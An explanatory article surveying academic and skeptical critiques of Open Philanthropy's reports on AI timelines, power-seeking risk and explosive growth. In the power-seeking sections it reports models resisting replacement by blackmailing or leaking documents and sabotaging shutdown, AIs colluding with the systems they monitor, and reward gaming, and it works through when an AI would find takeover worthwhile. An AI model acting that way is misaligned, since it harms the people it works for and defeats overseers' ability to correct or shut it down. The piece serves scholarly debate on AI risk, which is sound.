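# Academic and skeptical critiques of Open Philanthropy's Worldview Investigations reports on AI

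## The three reports and the outside reviews they received

Worldview Investigations was a research programme at Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grant-maker that has funded work on AI safety since 2015. Its researchers studied large, speculative questions that shaped where the organisation's money went. The main ones were how soon transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Three of the reports have drawn sustained criticism from philosophers, economists and forecasters: Ajeya Cotra's on when transformative AI might arrive, Tom Davidson's on whether AI could make economic growth explode, and Joe Carlsmith's on whether AI systems might permanently take power from humanity.

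A lot of money depended on the answers. Open Philanthropy has helped its main donors, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, give away more than $4 billion. In 2016 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued that there was a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, in an essay that is listed first in Coefficient Giving's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*. The team's task was to test such beliefs in public. Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalled an early summary of the hypotheses: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." The team wanted its reasoning to be clear enough that a thoughtful reader who did not trust Open Philanthropy's staff could follow it and either accept it or point to the mistake. The reports give their authors' views, not the institution's.

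Cotra circulated the biological anchors report as a draft in 2020. It uses the human brain and other biological quantities to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, then projects when someone could afford that much. Cotra's median date was around 2050.

Davidson's 2021 report is about explosive growth, meaning that world output grows by at least 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. Davidson examined what economists' models of long-run growth imply if AI could substitute for human workers. He judged explosive growth this century plausible, though far from assured, if AI could do nearly all human work.

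In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) split the argument that humans could lose control to AI into six premises and gave each a probability. Together, these probabilities implied about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe (an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential) by 2070. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%.

All three authors have since left Open Philanthropy. Davidson moved to Forethought, a research organisation, in early 2025. Cotra now works on loss-of-control risks at the AI evaluator METR, according to METR's staff page *Ajeya Cotra*. Carlsmith left in the autumn of 2025 for the AI company Anthropic, where he works on the constitution that describes how its model Claude should behave, according to Forethought's profile *Joe Carlsmith*. When he left, he put the chance that the technology companies like Anthropic are developing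 destroys humanity's future in double digits. Unlike his earlier estimate, this one had no 2070 cut-off. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

### Who counts as an outside critic

Few of the critics were complete outsiders. Open Philanthropy asked for the first reviews of Carlsmith's draft, and Carlsmith published them with his replies. He posted comments from twelve reviewers, two of whom he also thanked in his acknowledgments for input on earlier versions: the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public in that format.

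For later rounds of review, Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for a panel of forecasters to examine the report, and in 2023 it ran a contest with cash prizes for essays that might change its mind about AI. Jason Schukraft, who answered questions about the contest for the organisation, expected most entries to come from people who already shared its basic worldview. The organisers considered outside judges but decided against them because they wanted entries that would change their own thinking, which an outside judge could not easily represent. Carlsmith had a similar worry about himself, and wrote that the people he talked to most about AI risk were heavily selected for being concerned about it.

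David Thorstad, the most persistent of the academic critics, is also partly an insider. He reviewed Carlsmith's draft and, before moving to Vanderbilt University, was a research fellow at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which does the kind of philosophy that effective altruism draws on. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out, by evidence and argument, how to do the most good; Open Philanthropy has been its largest funder.) Thorstad does not call himself an effective altruist, but he accepts or sympathises with consequentialism, with the view that a larger total of well-being is better, and with maximising expected value even when the probabilities are tiny. He disagrees with longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate many of our choices, and with the claim that humanity now faces high existential risk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which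 regularly funds work on existential risk, paid for his paper against formal arguments that AI will seek power. He also co-edited *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), the Oxford volume that includes a chapter version of Carlsmith's report.

Thorstad has set out much of his case on a blog he started in 2022 as *Ineffective Altruism* and later renamed *Reflective Altruism*, after readers told him that the first title misrepresented its seriousness. Several of the blog's long series condense his journal papers, including one against the hypothesis that self-improving AI will quickly become far more intelligent than people. In "Exaggerating the risks", the series closest to Open Philanthropy's work, he examines published estimates one by one, covering climate change in parts 2 to 5, Carlsmith's report in parts 6 to 8, and engineered pandemics in parts 9 to 17. He repeatedly argues that estimates can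 be too high by orders of magnitude and that the evidence for them is often very thin. Because Thorstad accepts so much of the moral framework, he disagrees with Carlsmith almost entirely about evidence.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Each of Carlsmith's probabilities assumes that all the earlier premises are true. By 2070:

1. **Timelines, 65%.** It becomes possible and affordable to build "APS" systems. These have advanced capabilities (they beat the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as research, strategy or persuasion), they plan in pursuit of objectives, and they have strategic awareness, meaning that they model accurately what gaining power over people would achieve.
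2. **Incentives, 80%.** There are strong incentives to build them. Carlsmith's main doubt was that collections of narrow, specialised systems might do the same work.
3. **Alignment difficulty, 40%.** It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. Here he thought that ordinary testing would expose many problems, and that successful deception by an AI would require a rather specific pattern of incentives.
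4. **High-impact failures, 65%.** Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. Smaller accidents might prompt people to act before then.
5. **Disempowerment, 40%.** The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. **Catastrophe, 95%.** That outcome is an existential catastrophe.

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5.1%. Carlsmith asked readers to hold the figures very lightly. Using low and high values for each premise, he got results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

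Some of Carlsmith's wording is loose enough to affect his argument. He set no threshold for "strong" incentives, and commenters on the forum LessWrong later argued over whether $1 billion of annual spending would be enough. Garfinkel and Carlsmith also found that they meant different things by "planning". Garfinkel used the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. It simulates future moves when it runs with its search procedure, but in his view it does nothing similar without it. Carlsmith thought that a large enough network might run something like simulations internally, without a separate search, and that this would count as planning for his argument.

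### The academic reviewers' figures

Seven of the twelve reviewers gave estimates below Carlsmith's 5%, and five gave higher ones. The table lists the four philosophers who gave named reviews alongside Carlsmith.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Thorstad | Wallace | Tarsney | Levinstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 75% | 10% | 55% | 75% |
| Incentives | 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 65% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 0.1% | 30% | 50% | 65% |
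| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 95% | 40% | 80% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 0.5% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 98% | none given | 80% | 90% |
| Overall, by 2070 | 5% | 0.00002% | 2% | 3.5% | 12% |

David Wallace's 2% in the bottom row comes mostly from his doubt that APS systems will exist by 2070. If they do, his figures for the remaining four premises multiply to 17%, compared with 8% for Carlsmith's, so readers who expect these systems within a few decades have little reason to count him as an optimist. Wallace did suspect that people would have to understand an AI's goals quite well to build such a system at all, and he doubted that developers would instil goals by anything as crude as training data.

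Christian Tarsney was somewhat more hopeful that people would avoid the trillion-dollar failures. His last figure is also lower than Carlsmith's, because he thought that if AI systems disempowered humanity, humans might have been wrong to refuse to hand over power. Ben Levinstein wanted more attention to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AIs, humans' advantages other than intelligence, and the chance that people would give AIs power voluntarily. His final estimate was still higher than Carlsmith's original one.

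Thorstad's total is more than 200,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's, and two premises account for most of the difference. Replacing only Thorstad's figures for alignment difficulty and disempowerment with Carlsmith's 40% for each raises Thorstad's total from 0.00002% to about 0.7%, a 32,000-fold increase. Most of the remaining factor of about seven comes from incentives.

The exercise shows only where Thorstad and Carlsmith disagree and where argument could change Thorstad's mind. Thorstad gave his 0.5% for disempowerment assuming that misaligned systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, and he would be unlikely to accept Carlsmith's numbers alongside his own. On alignment difficulty, he wanted a positive case that AI systems would pursue power merely because it is useful. On disempowerment, he doubted that any loss of control would be permanent.

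An anonymous academic computer scientist gave an estimate almost as low, below 0.001%, though this reviewer may have misread the final premise. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, put the overall risk much higher, at 65%, and Soares put it above 77%. Both thought Carlsmith expected too much of humanity's response to early warnings.

### The superforecasters

In 2022, the philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX started a project to have Carlsmith's argument reviewed by superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. Open Philanthropy took over the funding when FTX collapsed. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, recruited 21 superforecasters. Each first worked alone, reading the report, giving probabilities and writing a review in a survey much like the one the earlier reviewers had answered. Good Judgment then moved the questions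 to a shared platform, where the forecasters could challenge one another, revise their answers and hear from other superforecasters who joined. It reopened the questions in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's last forecast.

The medians were higher than Carlsmith's on the first three premises, at 80% for timelines, 90% for incentives and 58% for alignment difficulty. They were far lower on the last three, at 25% for high-impact failures, 5% for disempowerment and 40% for catastrophe. The median for the whole argument was 1%.

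The superforecasters gave about twice Carlsmith's probability that the world would reach the point where dangerous systems are tempting to deploy, but also a much higher probability that people would then contain the damage. Their 5% for disempowerment gives some support to Thorstad's doubts about that premise, although it is ten times his figure. Their 58% for alignment difficulty does not support his estimate of 0.1%.

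Good Judgment also asked about artificial general intelligence directly. The panel gave a 40% chance that it would arrive by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200. The longer horizon and the condition explain some of the difference from 1%. The panel's 80% for APS systems by 2070 is harder to reconcile with its 40% for general intelligence. Carlsmith noted that the definitions differ, so the two answers can be consistent, but he wondered whether the differences justified so large a gap. One forecaster gave two sets of figures for two readings of "strategic awareness", a term that Thorstad had also found unclear.

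Carlsmith published his reflections in October 2023. His view had moved somewhat towards the panel's, but not heavily, because the written reviews had not persuaded him, superforecasters have less of a track record on questions decades away, and he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would put the risk lower than he did. He also regarded the final premise as largely a matter of ethics, on which skill at forecasting gives no special authority.

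He also gave reasons to discount his own resistance. He would have grown more confident if the panel had given higher numbers, so consistency required him to grow less confident when it gave lower ones. He conceded, too, that much of a forecaster's skill may lie in weighing considerations, a skill that a written review may not show. This concession weakens his complaint that the reviews contained few persuasive arguments.

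### Does multiplying the premises mislead?

Several reviewers objected to multiplying the probabilities of separate steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, had named this problem the "multiple-stage fallacy." Anyone who splits an event into enough steps and gives each a moderate probability will get a tiny product, however likely the event is. People tend to set these probabilities too low because they find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier steps have already happened, and because they avoid probabilities close to 100%.

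Garfinkel's six probabilities multiplied to 0.4%, which surprised him because he would have guessed closer to a couple of per cent. He thought the long chain of premises might have lowered his estimate, even if the argument does need all of them, and Carlsmith agreed that it might have. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the premises multiply to about 44%, well below the 65% he gave overall. Soares objected to the structure itself. He thought survival requires many things to go right, so the argument for survival should be the one with the long list of premises.

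Carlsmith had listed these dangers in the report. He accepted that multiplying his premises' probabilities gave a lower bound, since catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false (someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, for example), and he would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. But he did not think a shorter argument was automatically more reliable, because combining steps can hide how many things must happen. As a check, he restated the case in three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. Versions that estimated the chance of avoiding disaster gave about 95%. He conceded that this was a weak test, since by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

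A survey by Alex Bates in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* offers a somewhat better one. Bates put a modified version of Carlsmith's premises to 42 people recruited from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions had no 2070 deadline and assumed that someone had built artificial general intelligence. Asked directly for the chance of catastrophe, respondents averaged 23.2%, while their average answers to the separate steps multiplied to 18.7%. Among those 14, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. The gap is in the direction the fallacy would produce, but it is modest, and part of it may arise because people pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the others, which a product of averages ignores. Bates acknowledged flaws in the survey, including an ambiguous question about alignment.

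Bates used the answers to argue for less worry. Because people are very unsure about each premise, Bates gave each one a range of possible values and sampled from those ranges many times. The premises form a chain of conditions, so one very low value makes the whole risk low. Bates's best estimate of the risk was 1.6%, and the essay concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where it is under 3%. The essay won a third prize of $25,000, according to Coefficient Giving's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*.

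Suppose that there are three independent premises, and that the true probability of each is equally likely to be 5% or 95%. Seven of the eight possible combinations contain at least one 5%, and in those the total risk is below 5%. In the eighth it is 86%. Most worlds are safe, as Bates maintained, but the average risk across all eight is 12.5%, the same as if each premise were given a probability of 50%. Uncertainty about independent premises changes the distribution of risk but not its average. Bates's 1.6% therefore cannot be an ordinary average of the survey answers, which would be roughly 18.7%, and a funder weighing expected losses needs the average. This objection does not affect Bates's practical conclusion that funders should spend more on finding out which kind of world we live in.

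Carlsmith had tried a rough version of the same sampling on his own premises. It narrowed his range of 1% to 40% a little, but he warned that it missed some of the correlations between the premises. If the premises in the three-premise example were correlated so that all were high or all were low, half of the possible worlds would carry an 86% risk, and the average would rise from 12.5% to 43%.

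## Does the usefulness of power mean AI will seek it?

Carlsmith and Thorstad differ so widely on alignment difficulty mainly because they disagree about instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with many different goals will pursue some of the same means, such as gaining power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, building on work by Stephen Omohundro, listed several of these means: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing technology and acquiring resources. If an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to take control from people, then modest errors in the goals developers give it could make it dangerous.

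### From faulty objectives to power-seeking

Carlsmith's report applies the thesis to APS systems whose objectives are already faulty. If such a system sometimes plans in pursuit of those objectives, he wrote, then "in general and by default, we should expect it" to seek power in ways its designers did not intend. He reasoned that power helps achieve objectives almost by definition, and that a system that models the world well can recognize this and plan accordingly.

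Carlsmith did not think misalignment alone was enough to threaten humanity's future. He imagined an AI that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, supplies only one of the two towns it should serve. That could do a lot of harm, but not on that scale. He would worry far more if the same AI hacked into extra computers to plan its deliveries, or resisted operators who tried to remove it. As early evidence that AIs can discover the value of resources, he cited an OpenAI experiment with simulated hide-and-seek. The hiders earned reward only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for spotting them, yet they learned to control movable blocks and ramps because this helped them win.

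An obvious objection is that most humans understand power and do not try to rule the world. Carlsmith answered that most people do not try to build a billion-dollar company, because the effort would rarely be worth it, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Garfinkel had suggested another case: people rarely consider murder, perhaps because their upbringing has trained them not to. Carlsmith thought a better explanation was that murder seldom serves people's goals, and he expected people to consider it more often where it does. Both answers depend on the drawbacks and opportunities people face, which his statement of the thesis leaves out. He listed this part of the argument among those where his abstractions were most likely to mislead.

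Garfinkel also found the discussion of instrumental convergence unconvincing, calling it the weakest part of the argument in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the Open Philanthropy form he filled in as a reviewer. Talk of an AI's "objectives" made him nervous because it suggests that developers only have to give a system the right ones. He gave alignment difficulty a probability of 15%. He also proposed a restatement of the challenge that Carlsmith liked, which is that developers may have to build AIs that can work out how to seize power but choose not to.

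### Thorstad's three theses

In his 2023 blog posts on the report, Thorstad distinguished the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent would actually try to disempower humanity. He considered the first nearly trivial, since controlling more resources would also help toddlers and toads get what they want. Of the second, he wrote that "so far we have literally not seen an argument for this claim."

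In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) restated the distinction as three theses, which he kept when he broadened his critique two years later. The theses start from Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence, which moves from the first thesis to the second in a single sentence.

1. *Goal Realization*: certain things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations.
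2. *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity and cause an existential catastrophe.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, so Goal Realization holds for him. But he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Goal Pursuit therefore does not follow from Goal Realization, since an agent with several goals may refuse to sacrifice the others to one of them. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit also depends on how much power an agent seeks. Most people want a salary, but few will seize great wealth at other people's expense, and fewer still want to control the whole world. Thorstad thinks most of us would find such control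 unappealing even if we could have it.

The example shows that the inference fails for an agent with scruples, but not that AIs will have scruples. Carlsmith's thesis was about systems whose objectives had already gone wrong, and a bank robber's objectives would support a different prediction. But the objectives would have to go very wrong to lead to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

### How misaligned would an AI have to be?

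Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that almost any AI will be slightly misaligned, but not necessarily dangerous. For example, an AI might care a little too much about people drinking green tea. He describes two kinds of misalignment that could be serious enough to be dangerous. In "catastrophic underweighting", the AI considers some forms of human disempowerment much less wrong than it should. In "rapid swamping", it values some other goal so much that an achievable amount of success outweighs the harm of disempowering people.

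Researchers have documented two ways for goals to go wrong. The first is reward misspecification, where developers reward something that only roughly matches what they want. An agent rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. The second is goal misgeneralisation, where an agent learns a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. One agent trained to open chests with keys learned to seek the keys themselves, so it collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful.

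Thorstad accepts that some errors like these will escape detection, but he doubts that they will grow to the necessary size. The examples come from very simple systems, and he expects misgeneralisation to narrow as AIs become more capable and train in a wider range of situations. In his 2024 paper he had called a related difficulty the "wise fool problem", because theorists assume an AI wise enough to overcome all human resistance but too foolish to recognise or respond to the reasons against doing so.

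Thorstad's main evidence about modern systems comes from talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which he called far from the best model. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined an AI that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more drug trials. Thorstad gave GPT-4o the same single aim and asked whether it would give people tumours. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. It also rejected the idea of collecting keys without opening chests.

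These answers are good evidence against the fear that an AI will follow a badly worded instruction because it does not understand what people mean, but they are weak evidence about what an AI wants. Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that understand people well but have other aims, and such a system could give the same reassuring answers. Thorstad grants this elsewhere in the paper, writing that an AI bent on disempowering humanity would hardly help itself by announcing its plans.

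Experiments that test how models behave are more informative, and some from 2025 challenge his view. Anthropic placed models from several developers in simulated companies and let them read and send email. The models learned that they were about to be replaced or that the company's aims had changed. Models from every developer sometimes resorted to harmful acts such as blackmailing an executive or leaking documents. Some acknowledged in their written reasoning that the act was unethical and then did it. In tests by Palisade Research, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism so they could finish their tasks, occasionally after being explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

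An AI can know that an act is wrong and still do it, and Thorstad's conversations with GPT-4o cannot rule that out. Anthropic's experiments support something like Goal Pursuit for some agents in some situations, but they fall well short of establishing Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to protect their position or their goal, and a model willing to blackmail a fictional executive might still refuse to disempower humanity. Other work at Anthropic, on introspection and on the personas that models adopt, suggests that models are psychologically more complex than agents with one narrow goal. That fits Thorstad's picture of competing aims, though it does not guarantee that models will act on the better ones.

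### Arguments from arbitrary goals

Some theorists have tried to prove that power-seeking follows from very general facts about goals. In a 2021 model by Alexander Turner and colleagues, an agent that shuts down stays in a single state forever, and most ways of assigning rewards to states favour keeping more options open. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. By the same theorem, most reward assignments now favour entering Dreamland. Either developers can remove the threat by teaching AIs about Dreamland, or a clever AI will see that Dreamland's many states are worth no more than one, in which case counting an AI's options does little to predict its behaviour.

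In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to ask what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were random. He found that it would be biased towards leaving less to chance, preserving its current desires and keeping its options open. Only the second of these is on Bostrom's list. In an earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, written during a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, Gallow concluded that we should not consider it more likely than not that such an agent's choices would promote its survival, its intelligence, new technology or its resources.

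A critic on LessWrong replied that this conclusion does not follow, because none of Gallow's models includes an action comparable to acquiring resources or improving one's own mind. Instrumental convergence concerns actions that put an agent in a better position to pursue its goals later, which a model of a single choice leaves out. If the critic has described the models correctly, this is a serious objection to the odds in the draft. It is a weaker objection to the narrower lesson Thorstad draws from Gallow, that we can predict very little about what an AI will seek if we assume almost nothing about how it was designed.

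Nobody plans to give AIs random desires. Garfinkel compared this style of argument to reasoning that a car probably won't work because most arrangements of car parts don't. The comparison supports optimism only if training shapes an AI's motives about as reliably as engineers assemble cars, which Carlsmith regards as an open empirical question.

Tarsney (2025) takes a position between the two camps in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* Tarsney, who had also reviewed Carlsmith's draft, formalized the concept of power and found at least some truth in the convergence claim. But the claim may not predict much, because an agent's options can't always be clearly ranked by power. For example, either money or influential allies might give an AI more power, depending on what it wanted to do next.

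### Carlsmith's revision

Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, asked what would make an attempt to take over the world rational from an AI's own point of view. The AI would have to make plans, carry them out, and care about outcomes far enough ahead for a takeover to help. For example, a takeover would not help an AI that has five minutes to fetch a coffee if it cannot take over the world in that time.

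Whether an AI that meets these conditions would try to take over depends on how much it values its best peaceful alternative, how much it values the world it would control afterward, how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way (lying or killing, say), how likely it thinks success is, and how bad a failed attempt would be. Bostrom had described an AI that is asked to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world to keep checking that it has done so. Carlsmith pointed out that even a 1% chance of being shut down and losing the paperclip would make this plan less attractive.

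Carlsmith concluded that the classic argument relies heavily on AIs being so powerful that they could take over very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI has little reason to fear failure, and it can look for a route that avoids whatever it dislikes doing. For weaker AIs, the trade-offs are much less clear. People arguing for AI risk had rarely examined these trade-offs, and in a footnote Carlsmith called his own report "somewhat guilty" of this too. He credited Garfinkel, Gallow, Thorstad and the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, among others, with raising similar objections earlier.

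Carlsmith added those credits after a commenter listed several of the critics and accused the report of leaving out cost-benefit reasoning altogether. He replied that such reasoning had been part of his view from the start and quoted passages to show it. One describes hiring a contractor called Bob, who wants money for himself. This need not be a problem, because the employer pays Bob, keeps him away from the company's bank account and can rely on the law to discourage theft. The commenter withdrew the accusation and apologised.

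In the same reply, Carlsmith conceded more than he had in the essay, calling the discussion of instrumental convergence one of the weakest parts of the report. His thesis had argued from misaligned behaviour in some possible situations to power-seeking in some possible situations. A forecast of catastrophe has to be about the situations AIs will actually meet, and on those the report offered "more of a catalog of challenges than a direct argument". He did not think there was a very clean argument for expecting dangerous power-seeking from AIs that could not take over very easily. Thorstad had made a similar complaint in 2023. Carlsmith still thinks, however, that something like the classic argument applies once takeover becomes easy.

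In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (February 2025), Carlsmith said that he had left instrumental convergence "too amorphous" in earlier work. He extended the framework to other ways an AI might "go rogue", and argued that existing agents already meet many of the conditions on planning and motivation. He thought it was much less clear whether going rogue would be rational for them, even if they were superintelligent. Developers can therefore work on both what an AI wants and what it is able to do, much as societies reduce crime by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it hard to get away with.

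Carlsmith still found it "disturbingly plausible" that, if progress were very fast, the first superintelligent AI could take over on its own. He hoped that slightly weaker AIs would help prevent this by improving security and monitoring. But people would then depend on those AIs too, and they might cooperate with the system they were supposed to monitor. He expected that, by default, humanity would reach a point where it stayed in control only because its AIs chose not to seize power or people actively stopped them.

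### How likely would success have to be?

To illustrate what the framework changes, suppose an AI cares only about expected value and values its best peaceful option at 90, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed attempt at 0. If the chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth 100*p*, so the AI tries only if *p* is above 90%. If the peaceful option is worth just 1, it tries whenever *p* is above 1%. The table also includes a case where failure is worth −100, and another where the AI's dislike of the steps needed for a successful takeover reduces the takeover's value by 20.

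| Assumption | Threshold if peace is worth 90 | Threshold if peace is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover 100, failure 0 | 90% | 1% |
| Failure is worth −100 | 95% | 50.5% |
| The steps to takeover cost 20 | never attempts | 1.25% |

Goal Realization is true in all six cases, because the AI always prefers the world it would control to the peaceful one, leaving aside how it gets there. But its behaviour ranges from trying to take control with a 1% chance of success to never trying. Thorstad was right that the usefulness of power does not settle whether AI will seek it, and Carlsmith's framework now implies the same.

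They still disagree about which numbers are realistic. Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank belongs in the bottom left cell, where even certain success would not tempt the agent. He expects capable AIs to learn enough morality to end up in a similar position. Carlsmith worries that a very powerful AI would find a route to takeover that triggers none of its inhibitions. That would move it back to the top row with a chance of success close to 100%, where even a peaceful option worth 90 would not stop it. But he thinks the AI might not value takeover more than peace, because the world it won might be badly damaged or it might care about things it could have only by staying at peace. If it valued takeover at 85 and peace at 90, it would not attempt takeover even if success were certain.

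Critics also disagree about how much an AI would value the peaceful option. Barnett has argued that an AI with a strange goal, such as having a great many paperclips, could get rich lawfully by selling its labour and then buy them, without the cost and danger of fighting everyone else, including other AIs. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thought that such an AI would see almost no value in the peaceful option, because its values would have almost nothing in common with ours. Another doubted that takeover had to be violent or illegal, because AIs might spread an ideology that persuades people to submit. An AI trained only to avoid violence and crime would have no inhibition against doing that.

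Observing today's AIs can rule out some of these cases more easily than others. An AI with a 1% threshold would try to gain power even at very poor odds, so people would probably catch it. But an AI with a 90% threshold would behave exactly like one that never intends to try, until it judged that it was very likely to succeed.

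## Would AI that can do all work make growth explode?

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) asked how AI that could replace human workers would affect the economy. World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 23 years. At 30% a year, it would double in about 2.6 years and be almost 14 times larger after ten. Cotra's draft forecast had given about an 80% chance that AI would push growth to 20–30% a year by 2100. Davidson found no strong reasons in economics to dismiss growth that fast.

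### How the feedback loop works

Economists usually model output as a function of a few inputs. In Davidson's notation, *Y* = *F*(*L*, *K*, *A*), where *Y* is output, *L* is labour, *K* is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and *A* is the level of technology. A second equation, *Ȧ* = *A*ᵠ*X*, describes how technology improves. *Ȧ* is the amount by which technology improves each year, and *X* is research effort, such as the number of scientists. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find, and research effort has to keep rising to sustain the same percentage growth in technology. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated φ at −2.1 for the US economy, which means that each time technology doubles, the effort needed to sustain the same growth rate rises more than eightfold.

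For most of history, better technology produced more food, which supported more people, who had more ideas. Davidson thinks this loop is an important reason growth sped up over thousands of years. The loop broke around 1880, when people in rich countries began having fewer children as they became wealthier. Since then, growth in those countries has been roughly steady, because the number of researchers has risen fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. AI that could do any job would restore the loop, because firms could spend output on more AI workers, which would produce more goods and more ideas.

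Growth then accelerates if there are increasing returns to "accumulable" inputs, meaning that doubling all the inputs that grow with output more than doubles output. Suppose output is *Y* = *AK*ᵅ, where α measures how strongly output responds to capital, and research effort grows in step with capital. Growth accelerates if α + 1/(1 − φ) is greater than 1. With Bloom's estimate, the second term is 0.32. If α is 0.4, because machines still need human workers, the sum is 0.72 and the feedback weakens over time. If AI replaces all labour and α rises to 1, doubling capital eventually multiplies output by 2.5, even though ideas are getting much harder to find.

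Full automation alone does not determine how fast the economy would grow. If output is proportional to capital (*Y* = *AK*, where *A* is yearly output per unit of capital), capital grows at a yearly rate of *sA* − δ, where *s* is the share of output that people reinvest and δ is the share of capital that wears out. If capital produces a third of its own value each year, people reinvest 20% of output and 5% of capital wears out, growth is only 1.7%. With the same reinvestment and wear, 30% growth would require capital to produce 1.75 times its value each year, about five times as much. Growth therefore depends heavily on how cheap AI workers and robots become compared with what they produce.

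Davidson gave explosive growth by 2100 a probability of at least 10%. His central estimate was about 30% in the report and about 25% in a shorter summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. Most of that probability came from three judgements: a 45% chance that by 2080 AI could do any job a top worker can do remotely, an 80% chance that such AI would tend to make growth explode, and a 75% chance that no unforeseen bottleneck would stop it. These multiply to 27%. He wrote that on another day his answer might be anywhere from 15% to 60%. He thought growth was more likely to slow than to explode, at about 40%, because population growth is slowing and fewer new researchers will be available. The reviewers pressed him hardest on bottlenecks, which he had researched very little.

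### The economists' reviews

Davidson's report links to eight reviews, six of them by economists: Benjamin Jones, Dietrich Vollrath, Paul Gaggl, Anton Korinek, Jakub Growiec and Philip Trammell.

In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, Jones considered 30% growth very unlikely. Davidson had argued that growth had already risen tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, so another tenfold rise had some precedent. Jones objected that the ratio depends on the starting figure. If growth was once 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. History firmly supports only a rise of about three percentage points. Davidson agreed that this weakened the argument, but he still thought it a good answer to anyone who dismissed 30% without consideration, since an economist in 1600 could have used Jones's reasoning to rule out 3%.

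Jones also doubted that societies could absorb so much change. Twenty-five years of 30% annual growth would make people about 700 times richer (Jones rounded this to 1,000). This would require replacing much of the world's equipment and many of its skills very quickly, while owners and workers who stood to lose tried to block it. Davidson replied that AI could provide expert medical advice, teaching and legal help without much new infrastructure, and that raising everyone to the consumption of today's rich would be an enormous increase. Jones thought this was a different argument. Many countries are poor because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, and Davidson had not explained how AI would solve those problems. Davidson answered that poor countries also lack skilled labour, which AI could supply. He accepted that political resistance could cause long delays, but expected any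 region that allowed full automation to outgrow the others.

Another economist who reviewed the report thought it treated productivity growth as if it were output growth. If productivity rose by 30% a year and only a third of the gain reached wages, pay would double about every seven years. People might then retire at 35 or work 15 hours a week, so output might not rise at all. The reviewer put the chance of explosive output growth at roughly zero, even with AI that could replace humans in every task, but put the chance of explosive productivity growth at about 20%.

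Davidson replied that shorter working hours would matter little once AI did the work. The reviewer accepted that this would probably be true eventually, but asked how many robot servants one family could use. Davidson pointed out that countries competing for military power might never have enough of it, and that people might pay for ever more research into health. The reviewer agreed about health, and agreed that billions of people on low incomes could absorb a lot of growth before their wants ran out. By the end of the exchange, the reviewer was open to productivity levelling off at 100 or even 1,000 times today's level. That fits poorly with an estimate of zero, since a hundredfold rise in output would take almost 18 years at 30% a year. Davidson immediately edited the abstract because the reviewer had read it as treating explosive growth as the default.

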